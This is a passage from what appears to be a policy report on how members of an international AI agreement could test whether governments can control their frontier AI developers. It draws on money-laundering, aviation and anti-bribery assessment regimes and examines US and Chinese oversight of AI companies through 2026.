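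If many governments feign weakness, members will become more suspicious of those that really are weak. Suppose that, after a breach, every unwilling but able government in the example claims that it could not have prevented the breach. Members then hear this excuse from 176 governments, of which 160 are truly unable and 16 are lying. The 16 liars and 10 of the unable governments are unwilling, so the chance that a government making the excuse is unwilling rises from 6% to about 15%. Members therefore trust the 150 willing but unable governments less than they should, which gives those governments a reason to prove that they are telling the truth.

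A control test at entry makes it harder for a government to feign weakness later, because it must appear able to control its developer to be admitted. If it later claims that it had no such power, members can ask what has changed. The claim may still be true, because some governments that cannot control their developers will have passed the test by mistake. In the example, 63 of the 384 governments that pass both tests will have a breach, and 32 of those 63 are unable to control their developers. A member's claim of weakness could therefore be true about half the time, so members would need to examine its control again.

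Offers of help can provide further evidence of whether a government is willing. A willing but weak government has good reason to accept foreign technical experts, or inspectors who can enter a developer's offices directly, to help it do what it already wants to do. A government feigning weakness has reason to refuse them, because accepting would remove its excuse. Refusal would not prove bad faith, since a government might also want to protect military secrets or avoid looking subordinate to foreigners. But a government that repeatedly blamed its lack of control over developers while rejecting every means of gaining it would become hard to believe.

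### Whether states usually break agreements by choice

How suspicious members should be depends partly on why states usually break agreements. Chayes and Chayes argue that deliberate violations are infrequent. They point to three other causes: treaties are often ambiguous, some states lack the capacity to carry them out, and social and economic changes take time. They treat these causes much like legal defences, which a state in apparent breach can offer as excuses and the other parties can accept or reject.

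Their argument about capacity is especially relevant to AI. Some treaties govern only what states do themselves, such as the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. Only states conduct such tests, and any state can refrain from them. By contrast, a treaty that requires states to cut sulphur dioxide emissions is meant to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, so a government that signs it has to pass laws, write detailed regulations, and find the experts and money to enforce them. A treaty limiting how private developers train AI models would be of this second kind.

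Even rich governments can fail to control their companies' exports. UN inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had obtained supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany. Chayes and Chayes presumed that these countries were among the most willing and able to control such exports. Poorer states often had trouble with simpler duties. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully complied with a requirement to report their use of certain chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help.

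These cases show that incapacity causes some breaches, but not that it is the most common cause. Chayes and Chayes themselves say that nobody can measure the general level of compliance with international agreements. They treat states' tendency to comply as a working assumption because they find it useful for studying how to improve compliance.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high compliance may only show that states choose easy treaties, which require little that they would not have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who supported cuts to music education. She attends concerts in her own district and in a rival district that made no such cuts, and hears roughly the same small number of mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to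 easier music. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change that a treaty requires its depth, and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

They illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge tariffs of 100% if they did not cooperate. As the agreed cut gets larger, each state gains more from secretly keeping its tariffs high, so the threatened punishment has to grow. With the values they chose, a 5% cut needs a threat to suspend cooperation for two periods, and even a threat of permanent suspension cannot support a cut larger than about 37%. The exact figures depend on those values, but the model shows why good compliance with a modest agreement is weak evidence of how states would treat an ambitious one.

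In the 1920s the major powers agreed to an ambitious naval arms treaty in Washington, and several of them broke it. Downs and colleagues report that the Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than Japan had announced. Some of the treaty's terms were vague, but vagueness could not explain violations so large, and a state that could build such a ship did not lack technical capacity.

Their discussion of fishing is closer to the problem of AI developers because it concerns private boats. Compliance with many international fishing agreements was poor, and monitoring catches was expensive. But Downs and colleagues say the developed states responsible for many violations could have handled the monitoring if they had wanted to. These governments saw little point in making their own fishermen obey rules that other countries' fishermen would ignore. An assessor who saw only the uncontrolled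 boats might have judged the governments unable to enforce the rules, when they were unwilling to do so alone.

Oil pollution from tankers offers more evidence that penalties matter. For decades, ships discharged several times more oil than international rules allowed. Compliance became almost perfect after new rules required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water and let ports detain ships without the right certificate, which cost operators about $20,000 a day. Better monitoring was important because inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, but Downs and colleagues argue that it worked because owners also stood to lose money.

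The worked example also has a selection effect. If all 1,000 applicants joined without screening, 425 would have a breach, and 61% of those would be unwilling governments. After the entry test, unwilling governments account for only 14% of breaches. A researcher who studied only the screened agreement might conclude that bad faith was rarely a problem, when the test had kept most of the unwilling governments out. The causes of breaches in existing treaties are therefore a poor guide to the causes in an AI agreement with different entry conditions.

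Some governments are hard to classify as either unwilling or unable. A government might have the legal power to stop an AI developer but expect to lose an election or a large investment if it used that power. Putnam's framework would treat this as a domestic constraint, while Downs and colleagues would treat it as a choice. They describe leaders who give in to industries seeking protection from imports because the political reward is larger than the penalty for breaking trade rules.

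Whether a government is unwilling or unable to stop its developer makes little difference to predicting compliance, but it matters more when members decide how to respond. Heavier penalties, or larger rewards for complying, might persuade a leader who finds it politically damaging to act, but they would not give a government the inspectors, expertise or legal powers it lacks. Members can therefore ask whether the government would have stopped its developer if doing nothing had carried heavier consequences. If so, it was unwilling in that decision, even if its leaders sincerely regret the breach.

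Downs and colleagues suggest that states can cooperate more deeply by restricting membership to those that will not have to defect very often. They admit they do not know whether states must choose between a deep agreement and a broad one. Members of an AI agreement could partly avoid that choice by enforcing some obligations more strictly than others. Reporting incidents would usually require little sacrifice, so if a member failed to report one, the others could reasonably begin by asking whether it knew about the incident and offering help. A limit on large training runs would require developers and their host states to give up much more, so if a developer completed a prohibited run, its government should have to show that it could not have prevented the run.

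## Testing whether a government can control its firms

Some governments will promise when they join an agreement that they can control their developers, and others will say after a breach that they could not. The other members need a way to check both claims. Regimes on money laundering, aviation safety and foreign bribery already assess how well governments control private companies, and all of them examine how a government applies its laws as well as what the laws say.

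### Money laundering: separate scores for laws and results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, has issued 40 recommendations on preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Private companies have to do much of the work. Banks, for example, must check who their customers are and report suspicious payments, and governments must supervise the banks.

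FATF's *Mutual Evaluations* describes a process of up to 18 months in which countries assess one another. The country under review first submits its laws and regulations, and assessors from other countries spend about four months comparing them with FATF's recommendations. The assessors then visit and ask for evidence that the measures work. The country can comment on the draft report, but it has no say in choosing the assessors and no vote on the result. The other members can overrule a proposed rating only by consensus. The burden of proof is on the country, so missing evidence counts against it.

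Assessors grade the country's laws on each recommendation, from compliant to non-compliant. They separately grade its results on eleven outcomes, from high to low. A low rating means the country achieved the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all, according to the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.

Countries do much better on anti-money-laundering laws than on results. In the Basel Institute on Governance's *Basel AML Index 2024* (2024), 178 jurisdictions averaged 66% of the maximum score for their laws but only 28% for their results, down from 30% in 2021. The index's author, Kateryna Boguslavska, still described the gap as global in December 2025, according to Investment Officer.

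The gap between having laws and applying them effectively is especially large where governments have to influence private firms. FATF (2022) reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but only 10% supervised companies effectively. Of the 120 countries assessed, 97% had low or moderate ratings for preventing money laundering and terrorist financing in the private sector. FATF criticized many countries for taking a "tick box" approach to passing laws instead of focusing on results.

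Part of the gap may come from how FATF updates its ratings. Its 2022 figures for laws included improvements made after each evaluation, but its figures for results came from the original evaluations. A country that had since improved both would have shown progress only in its laws. FATF also does not re-rate a country's results when the country leaves the grey list, the public list of countries under increased monitoring. *Basel AML Index 2025* (Boguslavska, 2025) therefore assumes that such countries have reached at least a moderate level.

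A country can qualify for the grey list, for example, by receiving low ratings on six of the eleven outcomes or poor grades on fifteen of the forty recommendations. It typically has a year or more to improve before FATF lists it. To leave, it has to complete an action plan and pass an on-site check. Bulgaria committed to a plan in October 2023, and in June 2026 FATF judged the plan substantially complete and ordered a visit. FATF removed Bulgaria from the list in October 2026, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reported. FATF also keeps a black list of Iran, North Korea and Burma, and it asks other countries to take countermeasures against the first two.

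Grey listing can be expensive. An International Monetary Fund paper cited by the Basel Institute on Governance found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country is listed, although Croatia's economy seemed to suffer little. Listing also appears to lead countries to adopt laws against terrorist financing sooner, partly because banks and investors react to the list, according to a 2019 article by the political scientist Julia Morse. Iceland and Malta completed their reforms and left the list within about a year. But Cambodia, Nicaragua, Panama and Pakistan have all been on it more than once, so a country that passes can later fail.

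It is harder to know whether good ratings predict less money laundering, because nobody can reliably measure how much occurs, and the Basel Institute does not try to. The American Bar Foundation's *Global Surveillance of Dirty Money* (2014) argued that assessors need explicit objectives to judge anti-money-laundering regimes effectively. An AI agreement would be easier to assess if it set specific limits, because inspectors could at least check whether a developer had exceeded them.

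A good overall rating can also hide a serious weakness. In December 2026, FATF rated the United States high or substantial on nine of the eleven outcomes (Pycraft 2026, *FATF US evaluation 2026*). But it gave a low rating for transparency about who owns companies, as it had in 2016. A US law was meant to make about 32 million companies report their owners, but the Treasury narrowed the requirement to an estimated 11,667 foreign companies a year. The United States must now report its progress to FATF, but it is not on the grey list. Under similar rules, a government could pass a control test for AI with high marks in most areas even if it could not detect secret training runs.

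### Aviation: making airlines pay for weak oversight

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, audits how well governments oversee airlines, airports and air traffic control. Five of the eight elements it checks are things the government sets up: basic legislation, detailed regulations, an aviation authority, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are whether the authority licenses companies, keeps inspecting them and makes them fix safety problems.

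Before an audit, the government answers a long list of questions and submits evidence. Auditors then check the authority's files on site and visit some of the companies it oversees. The score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the government's arrangements are satisfactory, and the government must propose a plan to correct the rest. If auditors find that the government is letting a company operate below minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk, they raise a "significant safety concern". ICAO publishes the concern if the government does not resolve it quickly.

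The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) imposes a more direct penalty. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to, using the same eight elements. A team reviews the foreign authority's laws and records, interviews its staff and discusses any failings with them. The FAA then puts the country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO's standards and Category 2 if not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing American services but cannot add new ones or carry passengers on behalf of American airlines under shared flight codes.

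The FAA rates governments, not airlines, so a well-run airline can lose business because its government employs too few inspectors. That gives the airline a reason to lobby for stronger oversight of itself. The FAA put Mexico in Category 2 in May 2021, and for more than two years Mexican airlines could not add American routes while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law in 2023, and the FAA restored it to Category 1 that September. But Mexico had also spent about four months in Category 2 in 2010, so that penalty had not produced a lasting improvement.

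Thailand's case shows how long the consequences can last. ICAO publicly flagged a significant safety concern there in 2015, and the FAA moved the country to Category 2 that December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and began re-certifying its airlines. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Category 1 until 2025. The two bodies may not have disagreed for all of those eight years, since they make different decisions and the FAA reassesses countries only occasionally.

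Auditors have to examine oversight directly because accidents are too rare to be a good measure of its quality. Airlines worldwide have roughly two accidents per million departures. A country with 100,000 departures a year would expect one accident in five years, or two if weak oversight doubled the risk. Its chance of going five years without an accident would be about 37% with normal oversight and 14% with weak oversight, so a clean record would be only modest evidence that the authority was doing its job. This problem would be worse with AI if the accidents members most feared had never happened.

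### Bribery: checking that governments punish their own companies

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which came into force in 1999, requires governments to make it a crime for their companies to bribe foreign officials. Governments have a reason not to enforce this ban, because a bribe may win a contract for a domestic company while the harm falls abroad. The convention therefore forbids them from letting national economic interests or relations with another state influence investigations.

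A working group of the member governments reviews each member in turn. Early reviews examined the country's laws, and later ones have focused on enforcement. Two other members lead each review. They send questions, collect allegations against the country's companies, and visit the country to interview prosecutors, companies, journalists and campaigners. The working group then adopts a public report, which the country under review cannot veto.

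The working group later judges whether the country has carried out each recommendation fully, partly or not at all, but the reports do not give an overall score. If progress is poor, the group can demand extra reports, send a delegation to meet ministers, or issue a public warning, but it has no equivalent of Category 2.

OECD reviews give the following enforcement figures, which cover different periods.

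| Country | Period | Punishments for foreign bribery |
|---|---|---|
| United States | September 2010 to July 2019 | 115 individuals and 174 companies |
| Japan | 1999 to 2019 | 12 individuals and 2 companies |
| France | 2000 to 2012 | 5 convictions, only one of them of a company |

The countries' economies do not differ nearly enough in size to explain these differences. But the American figure includes many foreign companies, so it overstates how often the United States punished its own. A low count also does not prove that a government is failing, because its companies might be honest. The reviewers therefore collect allegations, since many credible allegations with almost no prosecutions are stronger evidence of failure. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, examined 47 countries in 2022 and found active enforcement only in the United States and Switzerland.

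Reviews have probably contributed to some reforms. In 2006 Britain dropped an investigation into arms sales by its largest defence company, BAE Systems, after Saudi Arabia threatened to end security cooperation. The working group sharply criticised British law in 2008, and Parliament passed a much stronger Bribery Act in 2010. After its critical review in 2012, France created an anti-corruption agency and a new kind of settlement in 2016. It used that settlement in 2020 to make Airbus pay about €2.1 billion.

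Foreign prosecutors may have done more than the reviews. American authorities had punished several large French companies, including the engineering firm Alstom, which agreed in 2014 to pay $772 million. In a 2011 study, the political scientists Sarah Kaczmarek and Abraham Newman found that countries became much more likely to enforce their own bribery laws after American authorities acted against one of their companies.

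A strong record of enforcement can also end quickly if a government becomes less willing to use its powers. In February 2025 President Trump paused most new enforcement of the American foreign bribery law, though prosecutors' legal powers had not changed. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June under narrower guidelines.

### Five questions for AI

A control test for AI could use methods from all three regimes. The earlier worked example assumed that 20% of governments unable to control their developers would pass the control test by mistake. Suppose that members checked only laws, and 60% of these governments passed. Expected compliance among the governments admitted would fall from 84% to about 75%, not far above the 70% that the entry test achieves by itself. Assessors should instead ask five questions about each decision on the map:

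1. Does the government have legal power over the decision?
2. Can it see what the developer is doing?
3. Does it have the staff to judge what it sees?
4. Has it ever made a developer do something costly?
5. Can the developer escape its authority or capture it?

**Legal power** is the easiest to check. Assessors could ask officials to draft an order stopping a particular training run, and to explain who would sign it, whether the developer could appeal and how long the process would take. A court ruling that upheld a similar order would be stronger evidence than the text of a law. A government could fake legal power by passing a broad law and then adding exemptions. The American rules on company ownership show how much a later regulation can remove from a law, whatever the motive. Assessors would therefore have to read the regulations in force and check them again whenever they changed.

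Assessors could test how much a government can find out about a developer by comparing what officials know with records from another source. For example, they could ask officials which models the developer was using internally, then check the answer against a cloud company's records of large training runs. Officials would fail the test if they had first learned about an unreleased model from a news report. Having inspectors with direct access to the developer's systems would be good evidence that the government can get this information. Officials could most easily fake this knowledge by repeating a briefing the developer wrote for them, so assessors should ask how they confirmed each important claim.

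Qualified staff are one of ICAO's eight elements because inspectors who don't understand an aircraft cannot tell whether it is safe. Under an AI agreement, assessors could test a government's experts by giving them a model with a known dangerous capability and seeing whether they find it. A government might borrow experts for the test from a contractor or even from the developer. To guard against this, assessors could check several years of payroll records to see whether the experts normally work for the government, and could choose which of them take part.

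A government's record of acting against its firms' interests is the most revealing evidence, but it can be staged. A developer could agree to delay a model that was not ready anyway, or accept a fine too small to matter to it. A government could also punish only small or foreign companies and leave its most important developer alone. Assessors should look for a decision that a major developer opposed, and ask for documents from before the decision that show what the developer had planned to do. The French settlement with Airbus would meet this standard better than a long list of small fines.

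Many governments will have no record of enforcing their AI laws because the laws are new. Assessors could look at how these governments have treated other large technology companies, or arrange a drill in which the government orders a developer to pause a training run for a day. A drill would show whether the order reached the right people and whether the computers stopped. It would be weaker evidence of whether ministers would give the same order during a crisis, when the developer might be months from an important breakthrough.

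A developer can escape a government's control if it can move the decision beyond that government's reach. Assessors would need to know which staff, computers and customers the developer could move, how quickly, and whether other host states had agreed to stop it. The developer's relocation plans would be useful evidence. A government could hide the problem by pointing to a large local office, such as Google DeepMind's in London, even though managers abroad could take over the work.

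Capture is harder to spot because a captured regulator may look impressive from outside. The FAA, which judges other countries' aviation authorities, let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation later found that the FAA failed to oversee Boeing properly and that its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in the company's favour. For AI, warning signs would include officials who depend on a developer to run their tests, or who regularly leave for jobs there. A government could fake independence by creating a separate agency that still relied on the developer for information. Assessors could ask for cases in which the agency's technical staff disagreed with the developer, and check how those disagreements were resolved.

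Assessors should publish the five answers separately and set a minimum for each, rather than average them, because a government may need all five conditions to hold to stop a breach. If each condition held with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the government would succeed about 59% of the time. If its chance of seeing the breach fell to 0.2 and the other four probabilities stayed at 0.9, it would succeed only about 13% of the time, but its average score would still be 76%. Assessors should also follow FATF in making the government prove its case, since it has much better access to the evidence.

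### Whether powerful states get easier ratings

Critics may object that assessors would be lenient towards powerful governments, and research on other international assessments gives this objection some support. In *The Relational Politics of Shame* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten found that governments reviewing each other's human rights records at the United Nations were more lenient towards their strategic partners. Axel Dreher and colleagues found in 2008 that countries which voted with the United States at the United Nations received lower inflation forecasts from the International Monetary Fund, in which the United States is the largest shareholder. Both studies are more about ties to the assessor than about power itself, but powerful governments tend to have more partners that depend on them.

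The evidence from money laundering is harder to interpret. FATF reported that over 80% of its own members had high or substantial ratings for understanding and responding to their risks, compared with 19% of countries that belonged only to its regional partner bodies. FATF's members may have rated one another generously, or they may have deserved the higher ratings, since they are generally richer and have larger financial sectors and better-funded authorities.

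Poorer countries have borne more of the penalties. In October 2024, more than half of the countries on the grey list were in Sub-Saharan Africa, according to the Basel Institute on Governance. That month, FATF announced new criteria under which it gives priority to high-income countries and those with large financial centres, and usually spares the least developed ones.

The American case suggests that assessors can criticise a powerful government with little consequence for it. FATF gave the United States the lowest possible rating for ownership transparency twice, ten years apart. Pycraft reports that the Treasury nevertheless said in the headline of its own announcement that FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. The FAA has downgraded friendly countries such as Israel, India and Mexico, but no foreign authority could impose a comparable penalty on the United States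 without badly disrupting its own air travel.

An AI agreement would face stronger pressure to be lenient, because it would achieve little without the United States or China. Members could reduce that pressure by keeping the rating separate from the decision to admit a government. As in FATF, assessors would propose the ratings, and the other members could change them only by consensus. Members could still admit a powerful government that had failed, but its failing rating would be public.

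## How much control the United States, China, the EU and the UK have

The United States and China host nearly all the frontier developers. The European Union has the most detailed law on those developers' models, and the United Kingdom has one of the most experienced government teams for testing them. None of the four would have passed all five parts of the control test by December 2026.

### The United States: a voluntary order, then a shutdown

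On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told federal agencies to design a voluntary review of new AI models. Developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also states that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. On that text alone, a developer could decline to take part.

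An earlier draft of the order was more demanding, with a 90-day review period, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but delayed, reportedly after calls from the investor David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Trump said he delayed because the order might get in the way of America's lead over China (Fortune, 2026). An assessor looking for signs of capture would want to know how much the calls influenced the delay.

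Ten days after the order, the government showed that it could restrict models as well as make requests. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that Anthropic had unveiled days before. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models and that Anthropic responded by taking both offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, was still offline.

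OpenAI limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the day Anthropic got Mythos 5 back. It had planned a general launch, but at the administration's request it began with roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. The government's approval for a broad launch was reported twelve days later, on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

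Both episodes are good evidence that Washington can make a developer do something it would rather not do. The Anthropic case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI might have chosen some limits without being asked. OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but it also said that uncertainty about the model's risks was a reason for a phased release.

The government may have misjudged the danger. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those already posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. If he is right, the shutdown still shows that the government could stop a release, but it isn't evidence that officials could identify which releases were dangerous enough to stop.

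### Power in law and power by pressure

The government issued Anthropic a directive under export control law, which exists to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, even though Americans also used the model. It sent OpenAI a request. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that OpenAI agreed because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also concluded that the voluntary programme was really a compulsory approval system.

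By July the administration was also deciding which companies got early access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, a choice the two developers had previously made themselves. The White House still called participation voluntary, but people familiar with the arrangement disputed this, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

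Pressure can work as well as law for a time. A developer will usually comply if the penalty it expects for refusing is larger than the cost of complying. If refusing a request carries a 50% chance of a $2 billion penalty, the expected loss is $1 billion. The developer would accept a delayed release that cost it $200 million, but it would not abandon a training run it valued at $5 billion. If a court ruling cut the chance of the penalty to 5%, the expected loss would fall to $100 million, and the developer would refuse even the delay.

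In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of its Claude models and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to comply. If it didn't, the Pentagon would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. These facts come from the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

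Anthropic still refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that these measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. So a company that switched off two models when it received a legal directive also rejected a demand backed by a commercial threat. The two cases differ in other ways, since Anthropic said that removing the limits would contradict its founding purpose. But they suggest that an assessor should not assume a developer will obey every demand because it has obeyed one.

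Courts have so far disagreed about the limits of the government's power. On 27 August the California court ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism, that the government had denied the company a fair process, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the relevant supply chain law. It found that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction, although the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

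A month later a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in a parallel case about a designation under a different statute, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority held that Hegseth had acted within the limits of that statute and the Constitution. One of the three judges dissented. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed similar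 rulings three times since 2018. Future threats of this kind will be more credible if the ruling stands than if the full court overturns it.

Pressure also depends on what the president wants. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Elon Musk, for xAI, and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", praised the companies for "self-policing" and promised never to stifle the technology's growth (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He also planned a board of about ten people to oversee the accord.

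On the same day, the White House issued an executive order on "super intelligence", and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms for the companies as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. This accord came less than four months after the shutdown of Fable 5. The government's legal powers had hardly changed, so control tests in June and October could have led to quite different predictions of how the government would use those powers.

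The June arrangements may last. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that voluntary frameworks tend to become expected standards once most of an industry takes part, and that companies which stay out may face informal pressure. The accord says that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. If Congress did so, a later president would need Congress to repeal the law. The Center for American Progress criticises the current system but accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants a law that allows temporary restrictions, with disclosure and review by judges. Such a law would give other governments much better grounds for relying on an American promise.

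### What Washington can see

Other governments cannot currently check how the American review works. The administration finalised its framework in early August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It had still not published the framework on 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about it, according to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

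According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still unpublished in October, and outsiders did not know whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the United States would have to change it before promising foreign inspectors access to models.

The order also leaves out much of what members would want to know. Its 30-day review comes before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, so a company that kept a model entirely for its own use would never reach the review, although it could choose to consult the government earlier. The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous in another way might not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to join or if 30 days was too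 short. Earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave a federal standards agency access to their major models before and after release, but did not include every frontier developer.

California imposes a firmer duty to report. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The largest developers must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small for these companies. State laws of this kind may not last, because a federal order of December 2025 directed agencies to challenge state AI rules. An assessor would also have to ask whether the federal government could promise other countries information that only California has a right to collect.

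The United States has less trouble finding qualified staff. The NSA employs some of the world's leading experts in computer intrusion. But its director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the process is responsible for catching mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards independently.

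American developers would find it hard to escape US government control, because their headquarters and most of their computers are in the United States. Regulatory capture is the greater danger. Industry leaders appear to have helped weaken the June order before Trump signed it, and Trump has suggested that the government could own part of the leading AI companies. A government that owned shares would have a financial reason to let those companies move quickly.

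### China: strong control over companies, less over research

China's written rules give the government more power over releases than American law does. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require any company that offers the public a service that could influence opinion to complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 generative AI services.

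The assessment mainly tests a model's answers. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies must draw at least 1,000 questions from a larger test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination and breaches of privacy. Passing the assessment would reveal little about whether a model could break into a computer network. China's registration of models is therefore good evidence that it can keep a chatbot off the domestic market, but weaker evidence that it could enforce a rule about dangerous capabilities.

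The *Interim Measures* also exclude companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore do not cover training a model or using it internally, two of the decisions that matter most to an international agreement. The regulator's first draft, published in April 2023, was stricter. It had no such exclusion for research and would have made companies responsible for ensuring that generated content was true. Companies and scholars criticised the draft, and the final version was milder, so even Chinese regulators adjust their rules when they fear holding back an industry the government wants to promote.

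Some of the Chinese state's influence comes from owning shares in companies. In 2021 an investment company linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. State investors took a similar stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba in 2023. ByteDance and Alibaba both train leading Chinese models. A director can ask questions and object to plans. But the stakes were in businesses that distribute news, video and other media, and the regulator was probably most concerned with their content. An assessor would need to check whether these directors receive plans for training runs.

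The best evidence of China's control is how it has treated its technology companies in general. In November 2020 regulators halted the $37 billion stock market launch of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market power. Both companies complied, and no court intervened. Informal pressure on an American developer may weaken after a judge rules against the government, but a Chinese developer has no comparable protection, so the Chinese government could keep up the pressure for as long as its leadership wanted.

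China's government also tries to keep people and technology in the country. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation algorithms to its list of technologies that companies need permission to export. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. These limits would make it harder for a Chinese developer to escape an agreement by moving abroad.

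AI companies can still move abroad. Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta announced that December that it would buy the company. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules on exporting technology, so Beijing still claimed authority over Manus after the move. Manus relied on other companies' models, however, and moving would be harder for a developer that needed thousands of chips and hundreds of researchers.

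Chinese companies cannot always do what Beijing wants. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek, a leading developer, to train its next model on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company. DeepSeek ran into repeated technical problems and went back to American chips from Nvidia for the training. Even under a powerful government, a company willing to comply may lack the technical ability, especially where an agreement would require new methods of monitoring or securing models.

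It is also hard to know what Chinese officials can see, because there is little public evidence that government experts test unreleased models for dangerous capabilities. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which a group of Chinese institutions launched in 2025, is a network of existing organisations rather than a single testing agency like Britain's. Local governments compete to attract and fund AI companies, so some officials who could report a breach may have invested public money in the company responsible.

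New legislation could close some of these gaps. *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (ifeng, November 2026) reports that China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Such standards could cover training and internal use, which the 2023 measures exclude. But the State Council, China's cabinet, included an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 and then left it out in 2025. Assessors should give no credit for the announcement until a law takes effect, and should then repeat the control test.

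### The European Union: legal power over foreign developers

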